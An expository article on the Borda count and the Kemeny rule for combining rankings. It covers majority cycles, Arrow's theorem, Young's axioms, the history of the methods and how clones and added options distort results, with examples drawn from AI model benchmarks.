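# The Borda count and the Kemeny rule: how they combine rankings and where they fail

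## Ranked lists, pairwise tallies and majority cycles

Rank aggregation means combining several rankings of the same things into one. Skating panels and hiring committees do it, and so do people who run AI models through several tests and want a single league table. The subject belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, and most of its vocabulary comes from elections. Two of its best-known methods are named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French scientist, and John Kemeny, a mathematician who published his proposal in 1959. The Borda count gives each option points for its position in every list and adds up the points. The Kemeny rule picks the order that disagrees least with the lists. There are serious arguments for both, but they can put different options first when given the same lists.

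### From lists to tallies

An option is anything being ranked, such as a candidate, a skater or an AI model. An evaluation is the source of one ranking, such as a voter, a judge or a test. A ranking puts all the options in order, without ties, and is coherent, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and ABC means A first, B second and C third. A profile is the collection of all the rankings, and the running example is a profile from 19 evaluations.

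| Evaluations | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | ABC |
| 3 | BAC |
| 5 | BCA |
| 5 | CAB |

The pairwise tally of A over B is the number of lists that rank A above B. The six ABC lists and the five CAB lists do this, so the tally is 11. The other eight lists rank B above A. The margin is the difference between the two tallies, which is 3. The same count gives the tallies and margins for the other two pairs.

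| Pair | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| B over C | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| C over A | 10 | 9 | 1 |

An option that beats both of the others in these comparisons is called the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival. This profile has none, because a majority places A over B, a majority places B over C, and a majority places C over A. Whichever option is ranked first, most of the evaluations place some other option above it. This is a majority cycle, and Condorcet's paradox is that coherent lists can produce one. The smallest example has three lists, ABC, BCA and CAB, where every pair splits 2 to 1.

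The cycle involves no contradiction, because different lists make up each majority. The ABC and CAB lists put A over B, all the lists except CAB put B over C, and the BCA and CAB lists put C over A. No list belongs to all three majorities, since it would have to be circular itself, so the three results need not form a consistent ranking. Changing a single evaluation can also break the cycle. If one of the five BCA evaluations became BAC, A would beat C by 10 to 9 and would be the Condorcet winner.

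### An order to discover, or a compromise to strike

The meaning of a majority cycle depends on why the rankings are being combined. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, the economist Peyton Young (1994) distinguishes two reasons that are often conflated.

One interpretation of the votes assumes that a correct order exists and that the evaluations are imperfect estimates of it. Suppose that each evaluation ranks any given pair correctly with the same probability p, somewhat above one half, and that errors are independent. With two options and a majority margin of m votes, the observed split is (p/(1−p))^m times as probable if the majority is right as if it is wrong. In Young's example, 100 people, each right 60 percent of the time, split 55 to 45. The margin is 10, so the split is 1.5^10, or about 58, times as probable if the majority is right. Condorcet proved that the majority's chance of being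 right approaches certainty as the group grows.

In the running example, the same formula, with the same 60 percent, gives the three majorities very different weights. The 14 to 5 split favours B over C by a factor of about 38, the 11 to 8 split favours A over B by about 3.4, and the 10 to 9 split favours C over A by only 1.5. If a true order exists, at least one of these majorities must be wrong, since no order can agree with all three, and the one with a margin of 1 is the most likely to be wrong. On this view, cycles result from errors in judgment. These factors depend heavily on the judges being independent, however. Two judges who share a teacher and make the same mistakes provide less evidence than two independent judges, but a tally counts them the same way.

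The other answer is that there is no correct order, because the evaluations measure or value different things. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public suite of tests for language models. On a set of formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models (0.65), ahead of Qwen1.5 (0.49) and GPT-3.5 (0.40). Qwen1.5 was the fastest, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output, then GPT-4, then Qwen1.5. If accuracy, speed and brevity count as three evaluations, then by majority GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. More careful measurement would not break this cycle, because the fastest model is not the most accurate one, and someone has to decide how much speed matters.

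Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined. They searched through combinations of measures for cycles among 23 models, so the result shows that cycles can be found in nearly every subject, but not how often three models picked at random would form one.

Most real profiles probably mix the two situations. Skating judges see the same jump with some error, and they also disagree about how much a jump should count relative to artistry. Even if a correct order exists, the order most likely to be correct may not begin with the option most likely to be best, so an analyst still has to choose which of the two to look for. Young (1988) found in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option, even where Condorcet's approach gives the most likely ranking.

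### From Nicholas of Cusa to Kemeny

Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher and missionary who died around 1316, designed elections for religious orders, in which the voters were trying to find out whom God wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Llull proposed the Borda count. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer disagree in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, and their evidence is better. One passage in Llull's novel *Blanquerna* is ambiguous, but a Latin text by Llull in a Vatican manuscript plainly describes comparing the candidates two by two and giving a point to the winner of each comparison. This method counts the majorities each candidate wins, regardless of their size.

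The Borda count proper appears in 1433–34, in the *Catholic Concordance* of Nicholas of Cusa, a young German lawyer at the Council of Basel who wanted a cleaner way for the seven prince electors to choose a king. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim describe the scheme in their chapter of Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto's *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (2008). Each elector received identical paper ballots, one for each candidate, marked with the numbers from 1 up to the number of candidates, and swore at the altar to choose the best man. He gave 1 point to the candidate he ranked lowest and as many points as there were candidates to the one he ranked highest. Nicholas almost certainly knew Llull's method, since the only known copy of one of Llull's election papers comes from Nicholas's library and is apparently in Nicholas's hand. McLean and colleagues think he departed from that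 method deliberately. They infer, reasonably, that he did so because Llull was pooling judgments about God's will, whereas Nicholas was dealing with princes who had territories to look after.

Neither scheme seems to have influenced the French Academy of Sciences, where Borda read a paper on elections in 1770 that was not printed until 1784. Borda objected to counting only first places. In the example Young uses to explain the objection, 21 voters rank three candidates. Eight voters put one candidate first, the most for any candidate, but the other 13 put that candidate last. Adding up positions reverses the order that counting first places gives.

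Condorcet's *Essay* followed in 1785. It contained a majority cycle among 60 voters, with majorities of 33 to 27, 42 to 18 and 35 to 25. Condorcet used probability to look for the ranking most likely to be the true one. He solved this problem for three options, but his treatment of more than three was confused. He also scorned the "method of a famous mathematician", meaning Borda. His objection, explained in a later paper, was that Borda's points mix the comparison of two candidates with comparisons between each of them and a third, so the method "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments".

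In 1959 Kemeny proposed finding a compromise between the lists by treating them as data points and taking their average. This requires a distance between rankings, and he used the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, usually called the Kendall tau distance. (His own definition doubled this number, which makes no difference to the result.) He left open whether to minimise the total distance to the lists or the total of the squared distances. Minimising the total distance is now called the Kemeny rule. Young showed that, under Condorcet's assumptions about error, this rule is also the general solution to Condorcet's problem of finding the most likely ranking.

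### Arrow's theorem

Borda, Condorcet and Kemeny each argued for a particular procedure. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead wrote down what any acceptable procedure should do and asked which procedures do it. He published the answer in a 1951 book and shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1972. His conditions, in their now standard form, are as follows.

- Any lists allowed: the method returns a result for every possible profile.
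- Unanimity respected: if every evaluation places A above B, the combined order does too.
- No dictator: there is no single evaluation whose order of every pair always prevails, whatever the others contain.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the combined order of two options depends only on how each list orders those two.
- Coherent output: the result is an order, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.

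Suppose the five CAB evaluations in the running example change to ABC. Every list still has A and B in the same order as before, so IIA requires the combined order of A and B to stay the same, even though C has dropped from first place to last in five lists.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options no method meets all five conditions. His proof takes some work, but a slightly weaker result needs only three evaluations and a few lines. It replaces "no dictator" with the stronger condition that the method treat all evaluations alike and all options alike. With IIA, the verdict on a pair can then depend only on its tally, so every 2 to 1 split must have the same verdict. If the majority's option ranks higher, the lists ABC, BCA and CAB give a cycle. If the minority's option ranks higher, the same lists give the cycle in reverse. Every 2 to 1 split must therefore be a tie. But then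 the lists ABC, ABC and CAB tie B with C and C with A, so a coherent result has to tie A with B. This violates unanimity, because all three lists place A above B. Arrow proved the same impossibility assuming only that no dictator exists, which is a much weaker condition.

Any method for ranking three or more options must therefore violate at least one of these conditions. Deciding each pair by majority satisfies all of them except coherent output, and copying one judge's list satisfies all except the ban on dictators. Listing the options alphabetically, whatever the judges' lists contain, violates unanimity. The Borda count and the Kemeny rule return a coherent order from any lists, respect unanimity and have no dictator, so they violate IIA.

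The first condition may be too strong, because sometimes only certain lists are possible. Suppose an odd number of voters are choosing a temperature, and each has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparisons of such "single-peaked" rankings never cycle. Gordienko and colleagues argue that test results for AI models have similar structure. They found single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In the other 2,060, at least one subject's rankings were not single-peaked. The philosopher Susan Hurley made a related objection about moral criteria, which, unlike voters, can rank given options in only one way. Her objection has some force for a finished table of results, but less for someone who must choose the method before next year's options exist.

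Most of the argument has been about IIA. Young gives two practical reasons for wanting it. Without it, people can swing a result by bringing in extra options, and a group choosing among the options in front of it has to worry about all the others it might have listed. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected with the example of the American presidential election of 2000. IIA makes voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the order of Al Gore and George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot and those opinions were real information about the field. The economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls the condition unjustifiably strong and argues that the impossibility disappears once the condition is suitably modified. If Mackie and Maskin are right, failing IIA doesn't disqualify a method, and it is more useful to compare the Borda count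 and the Kemeny rule by which changes to a third option can flip the order of a pair.

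## How the Borda count works and which axioms single it out

### Points, sums and pairwise tallies

In the Borda count, each list gives an option one point for every option below it. With three options, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. An option's Borda score is the sum of its points over all the lists, and sorting the options by score gives the combined order. In the running example, the scores are as follows.

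| Ranking | Evaluations | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| BAC | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| BCA | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| CAB | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 20 | 22 | 15 |

The combined order is BAC, even though 11 of the 19 evaluations rank A above B. An option earns one point each time a list places it above another option, so its Borda score equals the sum of its pairwise tallies. B scores 22, with 8 against A and 14 against C. A scores 20, with 11 against B and 9 against C. C scores 15, with 10 against A and 5 against B. B finishes ahead of A because it gets five more points than A does against C, and only three fewer in their direct comparison.

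Borda knew that ranked ballots and pairwise votes can give the same totals. His memoir, which De Grazia (1953) translated into English in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, proposes two forms of election, one in which voters rank all the candidates and one in which they vote separately on each pair. With three candidates, a first place on a ballot counts as a vote for the candidate in two pairs, a second place in one, and a last place in none. A candidate with y first places and x second places therefore gets 2y + x under both forms. Borda preferred the ranked ballot for practical reasons, since the number of pairwise votes grows quickly and reaches 190 with twenty candidates.

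Adding up margins instead of tallies gives the same order again. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) shows that an option's sum of margins is twice its Borda score minus a constant, the number of lists times the number of other options. In the running example the constant is 38, and the sums are 6 for B, 2 for A and −8 for C. The sums always add up to zero, so a positive sum means a better than average Borda score.

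People who compare AI models often use the Borda count under other names, such as average rank or mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. A model ranked r out of n on a test has n − r models below it, so it gets n − r points and a win rate of (n − r)/(n − 1). Its rank therefore determines both, and *fev-bench* (2025), which presents a benchmark for forecasting models, gives the proof of this relationship for averages over many tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses a version of the win rate in which each model also counts as matching itself, which doesn't change the order.

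| Option | Borda score | Sum of margins | Average position | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22 | 6 | 1.84 | 0.58 |
| A | 20 | 2 | 1.95 | 0.53 |
| C | 15 | −8 | 2.21 | 0.39 |

The equivalence depends on every test ranking every model, because missing results can make the measures disagree. Ties need a convention, such as counting each tie as half a win for both models.

### The smallest squared error in position

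The Borda order is also the closest to the lists under one measure of distance. This distance is the sum, over all options and all lists, of the squared difference between an option's position in the combined order and its position in the list. In the running example, it is 62 for BAC, 66 for ABC, 72 for BCA, and 80 or more for the other three orders.

Sorting by average position always gives the smallest total squared distance to the lists. Each list can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the positions of A, B and C, so that ABC is (1, 2, 3) and BCA is (3, 1, 2). *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) shows with a line of calculus that the point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of points is their mean. Here the mean is (1.95, 1.84, 2.21), which isn't a ranking because a ranking's coordinates are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. But the total squared distance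 from any ranking to the lists is a fixed amount plus 19 times its squared distance to the mean, so the best ranking is the one nearest the mean. If a ranking puts A above B although B has the better average position, swapping the two brings it nearer. Only the sorted order can't be improved by such a swap, so it is the nearest.

Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, uses the same squared differences, so the Borda order has the highest average Spearman correlation with the lists. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015) describes a statistical proposal that treats the consensus as something to estimate and orders items by their mean rank, which is equivalent to the Borda count.

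If a correct order exists, the Borda order is also the most likely one under a certain model of error. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) assumes that a list becomes exponentially less probable as its squared distance from the correct order grows. Misplacing one option by two positions then lowers a list's probability as much as misplacing four options by one position each. The Kemeny ranking is the most likely one under Condorcet's assumptions, in which judges make independent mistakes about pairs. Which method gives the better estimate therefore depends on how judges make mistakes, and a few lists are rarely enough to determine that.

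### Other point scales

The Borda count is one of many positional rules. These rules give each place a fixed number of points, never more for a lower place than for a higher one, and rank the options by their total points (Lederer 2024, *Bivariate Scoring Rules*). Plurality, the usual way of counting elections, gives 1 point for first place and none for any other. The Eurovision Song Contest gives 12 points for first place, 10 for second, and 8 down to 1 for the next eight places. Nauru elects its parliament with 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

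Saari (1985), in *The Optimal Ranking Method Is the Borda Count*, points out that many point scales that look different are equivalent. Adding the same amount to the points for every place, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the resulting order unchanged. With three options, first place can therefore be set at 1 and last place at 0, so only the value of second place, s, matters. Plurality has s = 0 and the Borda count has s = 1/2.

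In the running example A gets 6 + 8s, B gets 8 + 6s and C gets 5 + 5s, so the order is BAC for every s below 1. Saari's example is more sensitive to s. Nine people choose a drink. Four rank beer over wine over water, three rank water over wine over beer, and two rank wine over beer over water. Beer gets 4 + 2s, wine 2 + 7s and water 3. Wine comes last under plurality (s = 0), passes water when s exceeds 1/7 and passes beer when s exceeds 2/5, so the Borda count (s = 1/2) puts it first. Wine is also the Condorcet winner, beating beer 5 to 4 and water 6 to 3.

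Wine could not have come last under the Borda count, as it did under plurality, because it is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so their sum is positive. The sums for all the options add up to zero, so some other option must have a lower sum. By the same argument, an option that loses to every other can never come first. Saari proves that the Borda count is the only positional rule with these guarantees. He also compares how different scales rank the full set of options and every smaller set drawn from it. Any combination of orders that can occur with Borda points throughout can also occur with any other choice of scales, and with plurality every combination can occur. In some profiles, for instance, the plurality order reverses each time an option drops out. These results show which outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur in practice.

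Borda also worked out what share of first places guarantees that a plurality leader wins his count. With m candidates, the share must exceed (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds with three candidates and three quarters with four. When there are at least as many candidates as voters, only unanimity is enough. Borda thought this might justify the way "one nation to the North", presumably Poland, elected its kings. By the same formula, an AI model compared with nine others must rank first on more than nine tenths of the tests for its first places alone to guarantee a win.

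### What equal steps assume

Borda argued that if a voter ranks A over B over C, the step from A to B should count the same as the step from B to C, because nothing on the ballot suggests that the voter places B nearer to A than to C. This argument from ignorance gives a reason not to favour either step, but it doesn't show that they are equal. De Grazia observes that a critical stage of Borda's scheme relies on the assumption of equal steps.

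In a probabilistic version of the argument, the expected gaps between neighbours in the ranking are equal if the options' merits are independent draws from a scale on which every value is equally likely. If the merits instead follow a bell curve, the gaps differ. With five options, the expected gap is about 0.67 standard deviations between first and second but about 0.50 between second and third. Scoring scales with larger steps near the top fit the bell curve better than equal steps do there, but worse near the bottom, where the gaps widen again.

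*Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences* (2018) defines a property that follows from equal steps. A rule is balanced if swapping two neighbouring options in one list and making the opposite swap in another, possibly at a different height, leaves the result unchanged. In the running example, let one CAB list become CBA and one BAC list become ABC. A loses a point at the bottom of one list and gains a point at the top of another, while B does the reverse, so all three Borda scores stay the same. Under plurality, the same changes turn B's lead of 8 to 6 over A into a tie at 7.

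For AI tests, this means that overtaking the weakest model counts as much as overtaking the strongest. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) objects that such uniform steps amplify noise. On HELM, one collection of tests, the Borda order had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the ranking that the study takes as ground truth. The study's own method, which models the uncertainty in the rankings, reached 0.88. The 1, 1/2, 1/3 scale, which has larger steps near the top, reached 0.83. This closed only 0.02 of the 0.07 gap, so most of the gap probably has a cause other than the equal steps.

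### Young's four axioms

Another way to judge the Borda count is by the general principles that lead to it. In 1974 Young considered rules that take any number of lists and pick a winner, or several tied winners. He imposed four conditions, none of which involves points or positions.

- Neutrality: renaming the options renames the winners and changes nothing else. If A and B trade names throughout the running example, the winner changes from B to A.
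- Consistency: if two separate groups of lists have any winners in common, those common winners are the winners of the two groups together. Three ABC, one BAC, three BCA and three CAB lists from the running example give B 11 points to A's 10. The remaining nine lists also give B 11 to A's 10, so B has to win overall.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one list, its first option wins. A single CAB list makes C the winner.
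- Cancellation: if the lists split evenly on every pair, all the options tie. ABC and CBA together produce a three-way tie.

Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Later work, described in *The Borda class* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2021), showed that a rule is positional exactly when it satisfies neutrality, consistency, equal treatment of voters and a continuity condition, which requires that enough copies of one group of lists outweigh any fixed group of others. Among positional rules in which a higher place always earns more points, only the Borda count satisfies cancellation. Plurality violates cancellation because the lists ABC and CBA give A and C one point each and B none.

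Consistency rules out some appealing repairs of the Borda count. One of these, the Baldwin rule, removes the option with the lowest score, recalculates the scores for those that remain, and repeats. Goto and Nakada give an example in which three ABC lists, two BCA and one CAB give A and B equal Borda scores, with C last. With C removed, A beats B by 4 to 2. Now add four lists each of BAC, CBA and ACB, which by themselves give all three options the same score. C is still last and drops out, but B now beats A by 10 to 8, so adding lists that tie all three options has changed the winner, which violates consistency. Goto and Nakada prove that every rule that eliminates options by Borda score has this flaw. Someone who likes these rules may reasonably answer that the added lists were not neutral between A and B, since 8 of the 12 put B above A.

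### Why no other rule satisfies them

The proof uses the axioms to strip a profile down until only the Borda scores remain. The running example is enough to show how.

The first step is to show that the winners depend only on the margins. Take two profiles, P and Q, with the same margins, and let R be P with every list reversed. P and R together split evenly on every pair, so by cancellation all options tie. The same is true of Q and R together. By consistency, adding a group in which everything ties doesn't change the winners. P, Q and R together therefore have the same winners as P, because everything ties in Q and R together, and the same winners as Q, because everything ties in P and R together. So P and Q have the same winners. Margins don't depend on who submitted which list, so Young didn't have to assume equal treatment of voters, which follows from the axioms.

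The lists ABC, BCA and CAB form a pure majority cycle. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three lists in a different order. By neutrality, the renaming must leave the set of winners unchanged, and the only set it leaves unchanged is all three options. The cycle is therefore a tie, and by consistency adding or removing such a cycle doesn't change the winners.

By consistency, three copies of the running profile have the same winners as one copy. Their margins are 9 for A over B, 27 for B over C and 3 for C over A. The average is 13, and removing 13 cycles leaves B ahead of A by 4, B ahead of C by 14 and A ahead of C by 10. In the original profile, the sums of margins are 6 for B, 2 for A and −8 for C. The remaining margins are the differences between these sums, so they depend only on the Borda scores.

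To find the winner, we can use a profile of seven BAC lists, five ABC and two BCA, which has exactly these margins. C cannot win in the group made up of five BAC lists and the five ABC lists. If it did, adding the same ten lists reversed, which all rank C first, would make C the sole winner, but cancellation requires a tie. By neutrality, A and B win this group together. The other four lists all rank B first, so by faithfulness and consistency B alone wins there. B is the only winner common to both groups, so B wins the whole profile.

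Young's proof covers any number of options, using linear algebra and a theorem about graphs instead of this arithmetic. *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (2022) extends the rule step by step from whole-number inputs to fractional ones, which removes the need to make copies, and proves the result more generally for networks of comparisons.

Advocates of majority rule will object to removing the cycles, because doing so erases A's 11-to-8 majority over B and leaves B ahead of A. The four axioms imply that a majority cycle contains no information about which option is best, so anyone who thinks a cycle's larger majorities deserve more trust than its smaller ones has to reject at least one axiom.

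### Full rankings and circular lists

Young's theorem covers only the choice of winners, and a league table needs a complete order. Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981) proved the corresponding result for rankings in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*. They keep neutrality and cancellation, and apply consistency to pairs. If the rule ranks A at least as high as B for each of two groups of lists, it must do the same for the combined group, and it must put A strictly ahead if it did so for either group. They replace faithfulness with monotonicity. If A is at least level with B, and one list then changes to favour A more against some third option C, A must end up strictly ahead of B. This makes the order of A and B depend on C, which directly contradicts IIA.

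Their lists need not be coherent. An evaluation only has to compare every pair, so it may place A over B, B over C and C over A. For example, in a tournament where everyone plays everyone else in each round, the theorem singles out ranking by total wins. It would also apply to a judge who compares AI models' answers two at a time and contradicts himself.

Allowing circular lists also makes the proof short. It first uses the upside-down lists from above to show that only the margins matter. Nitzan and Rubinstein then move wins from one list to another, without changing any tally, until the option with more total wins has at least as many as its rival in every list. They show that within a single list the option with more wins must rank higher, and consistency extends this to the whole profile.

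They also show that none of the four conditions is redundant by giving, for each, a rule that violates only that condition. Ranking by Borda score from lowest to highest violates only monotonicity. Multiplying each option's sum of margins by a number attached to its name violates only neutrality. Ranking options by how many majority comparisons they win or tie, with the Borda score to break ties, violates only consistency. Apart from the tie-break, this last rule is close to the method Llull described.

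Other sets of axioms also lead to the Borda count. Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* gives one that replaces IIA with a weaker condition.

### When the evaluations are tests

These axioms come from voting theory, and some are less convincing when the rankings come from tests. Neutrality, the easiest to accept, means that no model gets special treatment because of its name or developer. A league table violates it only through details such as breaking ties alphabetically.

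Consistency also looks attractive, since a model that leads on the coding tests and on the reasoning tests should lead on the two sets combined. But consistency and cancellation jointly require every test to count the same, whether it has 50 questions or 5,000. Borda justified equal weight by the "presumed equality of all the electors", a reason that doesn't carry over to tests. It also isn't obvious what counts as one test. Suppose the five BCA lists in the running example came from five parts of one exam. If the organisers counted the exam once, the scores would be 20 for A, 14 for B and 11 for C, and A would lead. An analyst can weight the tests to correct for this, but the axioms don't determine the weights.

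Faithfulness means that a league table based on one test reproduces that test's order. A voter's ranking can't be wrong about what the voter wants, but a test can put two models in the wrong order by chance, and a faithful rule applied to that test alone repeats the mistake.

Cancellation is the most demanding of the four axioms. If two voters have opposite preferences, a tie is a fair result. But if a mathematics test ranks three models ABC and a speed test ranks them CBA, the Borda count also ties all three, although a buyer who needs mathematics should choose A. The three language models that Gordienko and colleagues compared on accuracy, speed and brevity get 3 points each, so they also tie. Cancellation also gives a precisely measured difference the same weight as an opposite difference that may be luck. It is reasonable only if the tests are about equally reliable and the user cares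 about them equally.

Young's theorem relies on a consistency condition about merging groups of lists, which may seem irrelevant to a benchmark with a fixed set of tests. Mihara (2017), in *Characterizing the Borda ranking rule for a fixed population*, largely answers this objection. With the set of evaluations held fixed and no consistency condition, the Borda count is still the only rule that satisfies a weak form of neutrality, a requirement that the ranking respond to improvements, and a version of cancellation. So even for a fixed set of tests, the case for the Borda count depends largely on whether opposite results should cancel.

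## Where the Borda count fails

The axioms behind the Borda count let opposite results cancel and give no special standing to a majority, so an option that most lists rank first can lose. For example, suppose three lists rank the options XYZ and two rank them YZX. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, Y beats X by 7 points to 6, although three of the five lists rank X first.

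| Ranking | Evaluations | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| YZX | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Y wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five lists put X first. Without Z, the Borda count amounts to a majority vote, and X beats Y by 3 to 2. Adding Z, the weakest option, therefore changes the winner. Every list places Z directly below Y, as it would a slightly worse copy of Y, so anyone who wanted Y to win could have entered such a copy.

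### Losing with a majority

X is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both Y and Z by 3 to 2. With three options, a Condorcet winner can lose the Borda count only if there are at least five lists. In four lists it beats each rival by at least 3 to 1, so it has at least 6 points, and no rival can have more than 5. In three lists a rival can tie it at 4 points but can't get ahead.

Defenders of the Borda count can point out that Y is never worse than second, while X is last on two lists. A committee that has to live with its choice may prefer Y for that reason, but it would have to tell three of its five members that Y had beaten the option they all ranked first.

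A Condorcet winner can lose under the Borda count, but it can't come last, because its pairwise margins are all positive, which puts its score above the average. In the five lists, the average is 5 points and X has 6.

The scores give no further information about who the Condorcet winner might be. Goto and Nakada prove that any option with an above-average score could be the Condorcet winner in some other profile with the same scores, if one allows for copying all the lists the same number of times. The running example has no Condorcet winner, but ten ABC lists, three BCA and six CBA give the same scores as its 19 lists and make A the Condorcet winner, since 10 of the 19 put A first. A table of Borda scores or mean win rates would be identical in the two cases.

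In the late 1970s William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn calculated how often the Borda count picks the Condorcet winner when each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. With three options and a very large electorate, a Condorcet winner exists about 91 percent of the time. When one exists, the Borda count picks it about 90 percent of the time, and plurality about 76 percent. Voters in this model have no underlying agreement, so majorities are narrow. When rankings scatter around a common order, the winners are clearer and the Borda count conflicts less often with majority comparisons.

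### When an option enters or leaves

In the running example, the Borda order is BAC. If C drops out, A beats B by 11 to 8. If B drops out, C beats A by 10 to 9, although A had five more points than C in the full count. If A drops out, B still ranks above C.

Some of these reversals are unavoidable. Most methods, including the Borda count, decide between two options by majority. In a majority cycle of three options, whichever option wins would lose head to head to one of the others, and that other option wins if the third withdraws. No method that decides this way could have prevented every reversal in the running example. The five lists contain no cycle, however. A method that always picked the Condorcet winner would choose X with or without Z, so the reversal there is due to the Borda count.

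Saari's work on subsets shows how far such reversals can go. If options are added one at a time and any order is chosen for each resulting set, some profile makes all of those orders the Borda orders. When an option is added, each existing option's sum of margins changes by its margin over the new one. The earlier comparisons don't restrict these new margins, so they can produce any new order.

The remaining step is to find lists with the required margins. Two lists can give one option a margin of 2 over another and leave every other pair tied. The first list has the two options on top, with the favored one first, followed by the rest. The second has the rest in reverse order, followed by the same two options in the same order. Combining enough pairs of lists like these produces any set of even margins.

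For example, suppose A beats B by a margin of 2. Then C enters, beating A by 6 and losing to B by 2. Finally D enters, losing to A by 10 and to B by 2 but beating C by 6.

| Options | Sums of margins | Borda order |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A 2, B −2 | AB |
| A, B, C | C 4, B 0, A −4 | CBA |
| A, B, C, D | A 6, B 2, C −2, D −6 | ABCD |

D finishes last, yet its entry turns the order of the other three upside down.

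This freedom applies to one chain at a time. The orders can't be arbitrary across all subsets at once, because an option that wins every pair can't finish last in the full set. Other positional rules allow at least as many combinations of orders as the Borda count does, so a different point scale would not reduce the number of possible reversals.

### Weaker copies

Clones are options that stand next to each other in every list, usually because they are similar. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed, with plurality elections in mind, that the entry of clones should not affect the result. In those elections, two similar candidates can split the votes of the same supporters and let a rival win. Under the Borda count the danger is often the opposite, because a clone that every list places just below the original helps the original.

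When Z enters directly below Y on each of the five lists, Y gains a point from every list, while X gains a point only from the lists that rank it above Y. So Y goes from 2 points to 7, and X goes from 3 to 6. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) uses the same five lists, with other names, to show that the Borda count is not immune to clones.

More copies overturn larger majorities. If k copies of Y are added, each directly below the one before, X stays ahead only if more than (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the lists rank it above Y. That is two thirds with one copy and nine tenths with eight. Borda found that a plurality leader needs this same share to be sure of winning among k + 2 options, the total here. In the running example, adding one or two copies of either losing option is enough to make it win.

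| Copies entered | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 22 | 15 | B |
| One below A | 39 | 30 | 25 | A |
| Two below C | 38 | 50 | 53 | C |

On a leaderboard of AI models, the copies might be a developer's older or smaller models, each slightly worse than its newest one on every test. Entering them raises the newest model's mean win rate, whether or not the developer intends it.

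Copies that are about as good as the original do less harm. If half the lists put Z just above Y and half put it just below, Y gains half a point per list on average. X, which a majority ranks above Y, gains more than that and keeps its lead. Goto generalises this by supposing that the original ranks above its copy in a fixed share p of the lists. With at most three options, for each value of p, some point scale keeps the original winners, and for an even split that scale is the Borda count. With four or more options, if p is not 0 or 1, the only positional rule that always keeps the original winners is the one that ties everything.

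Plurality also passes the test if every list puts the copy just below the original, because the copy never takes a first place. But when lists disagree about which of two similar options is better, plurality splits the vote between them. So no point scale can solve the problem of clones in general.

### What the options in between can reveal

Maskin accepts that the Borda count violates IIA but argues that IIA is the wrong requirement. Suppose 45 of 100 voters rank three options ACB and the other 55 rank them BAC. A gets 145 points, B gets 110 and C gets 45. If the 45 voters change their ranking to ABC, B rises to 155 and overtakes A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. IIA rules out this change of winner. Maskin thinks the change may be right, because where the 45 voters place C indicates how strongly they prefer A to B.

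The argument assumes an observer who knows nothing about the options beforehand, so that any of them is equally likely to be the one a voter values most, second most or least. Suppose a voter values one of the options A, B and C at 10, another at 6 and the third at 1. The gap between A and B is 9 if the voter ranks them ACB, 4 if ABC and 5 if CAB. Whatever the three values are, the gap is larger when C stands between A and B. The observer can't conclude anything else from the ranking alone, since the gap could be larger under ABC than under CAB, or smaller.

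Maskin therefore replaces IIA with a weaker condition. The combined order of two options may depend only on how each list orders them and how many other options it places between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition because, within each list, two options' scores differ by one more than the number of options between them.

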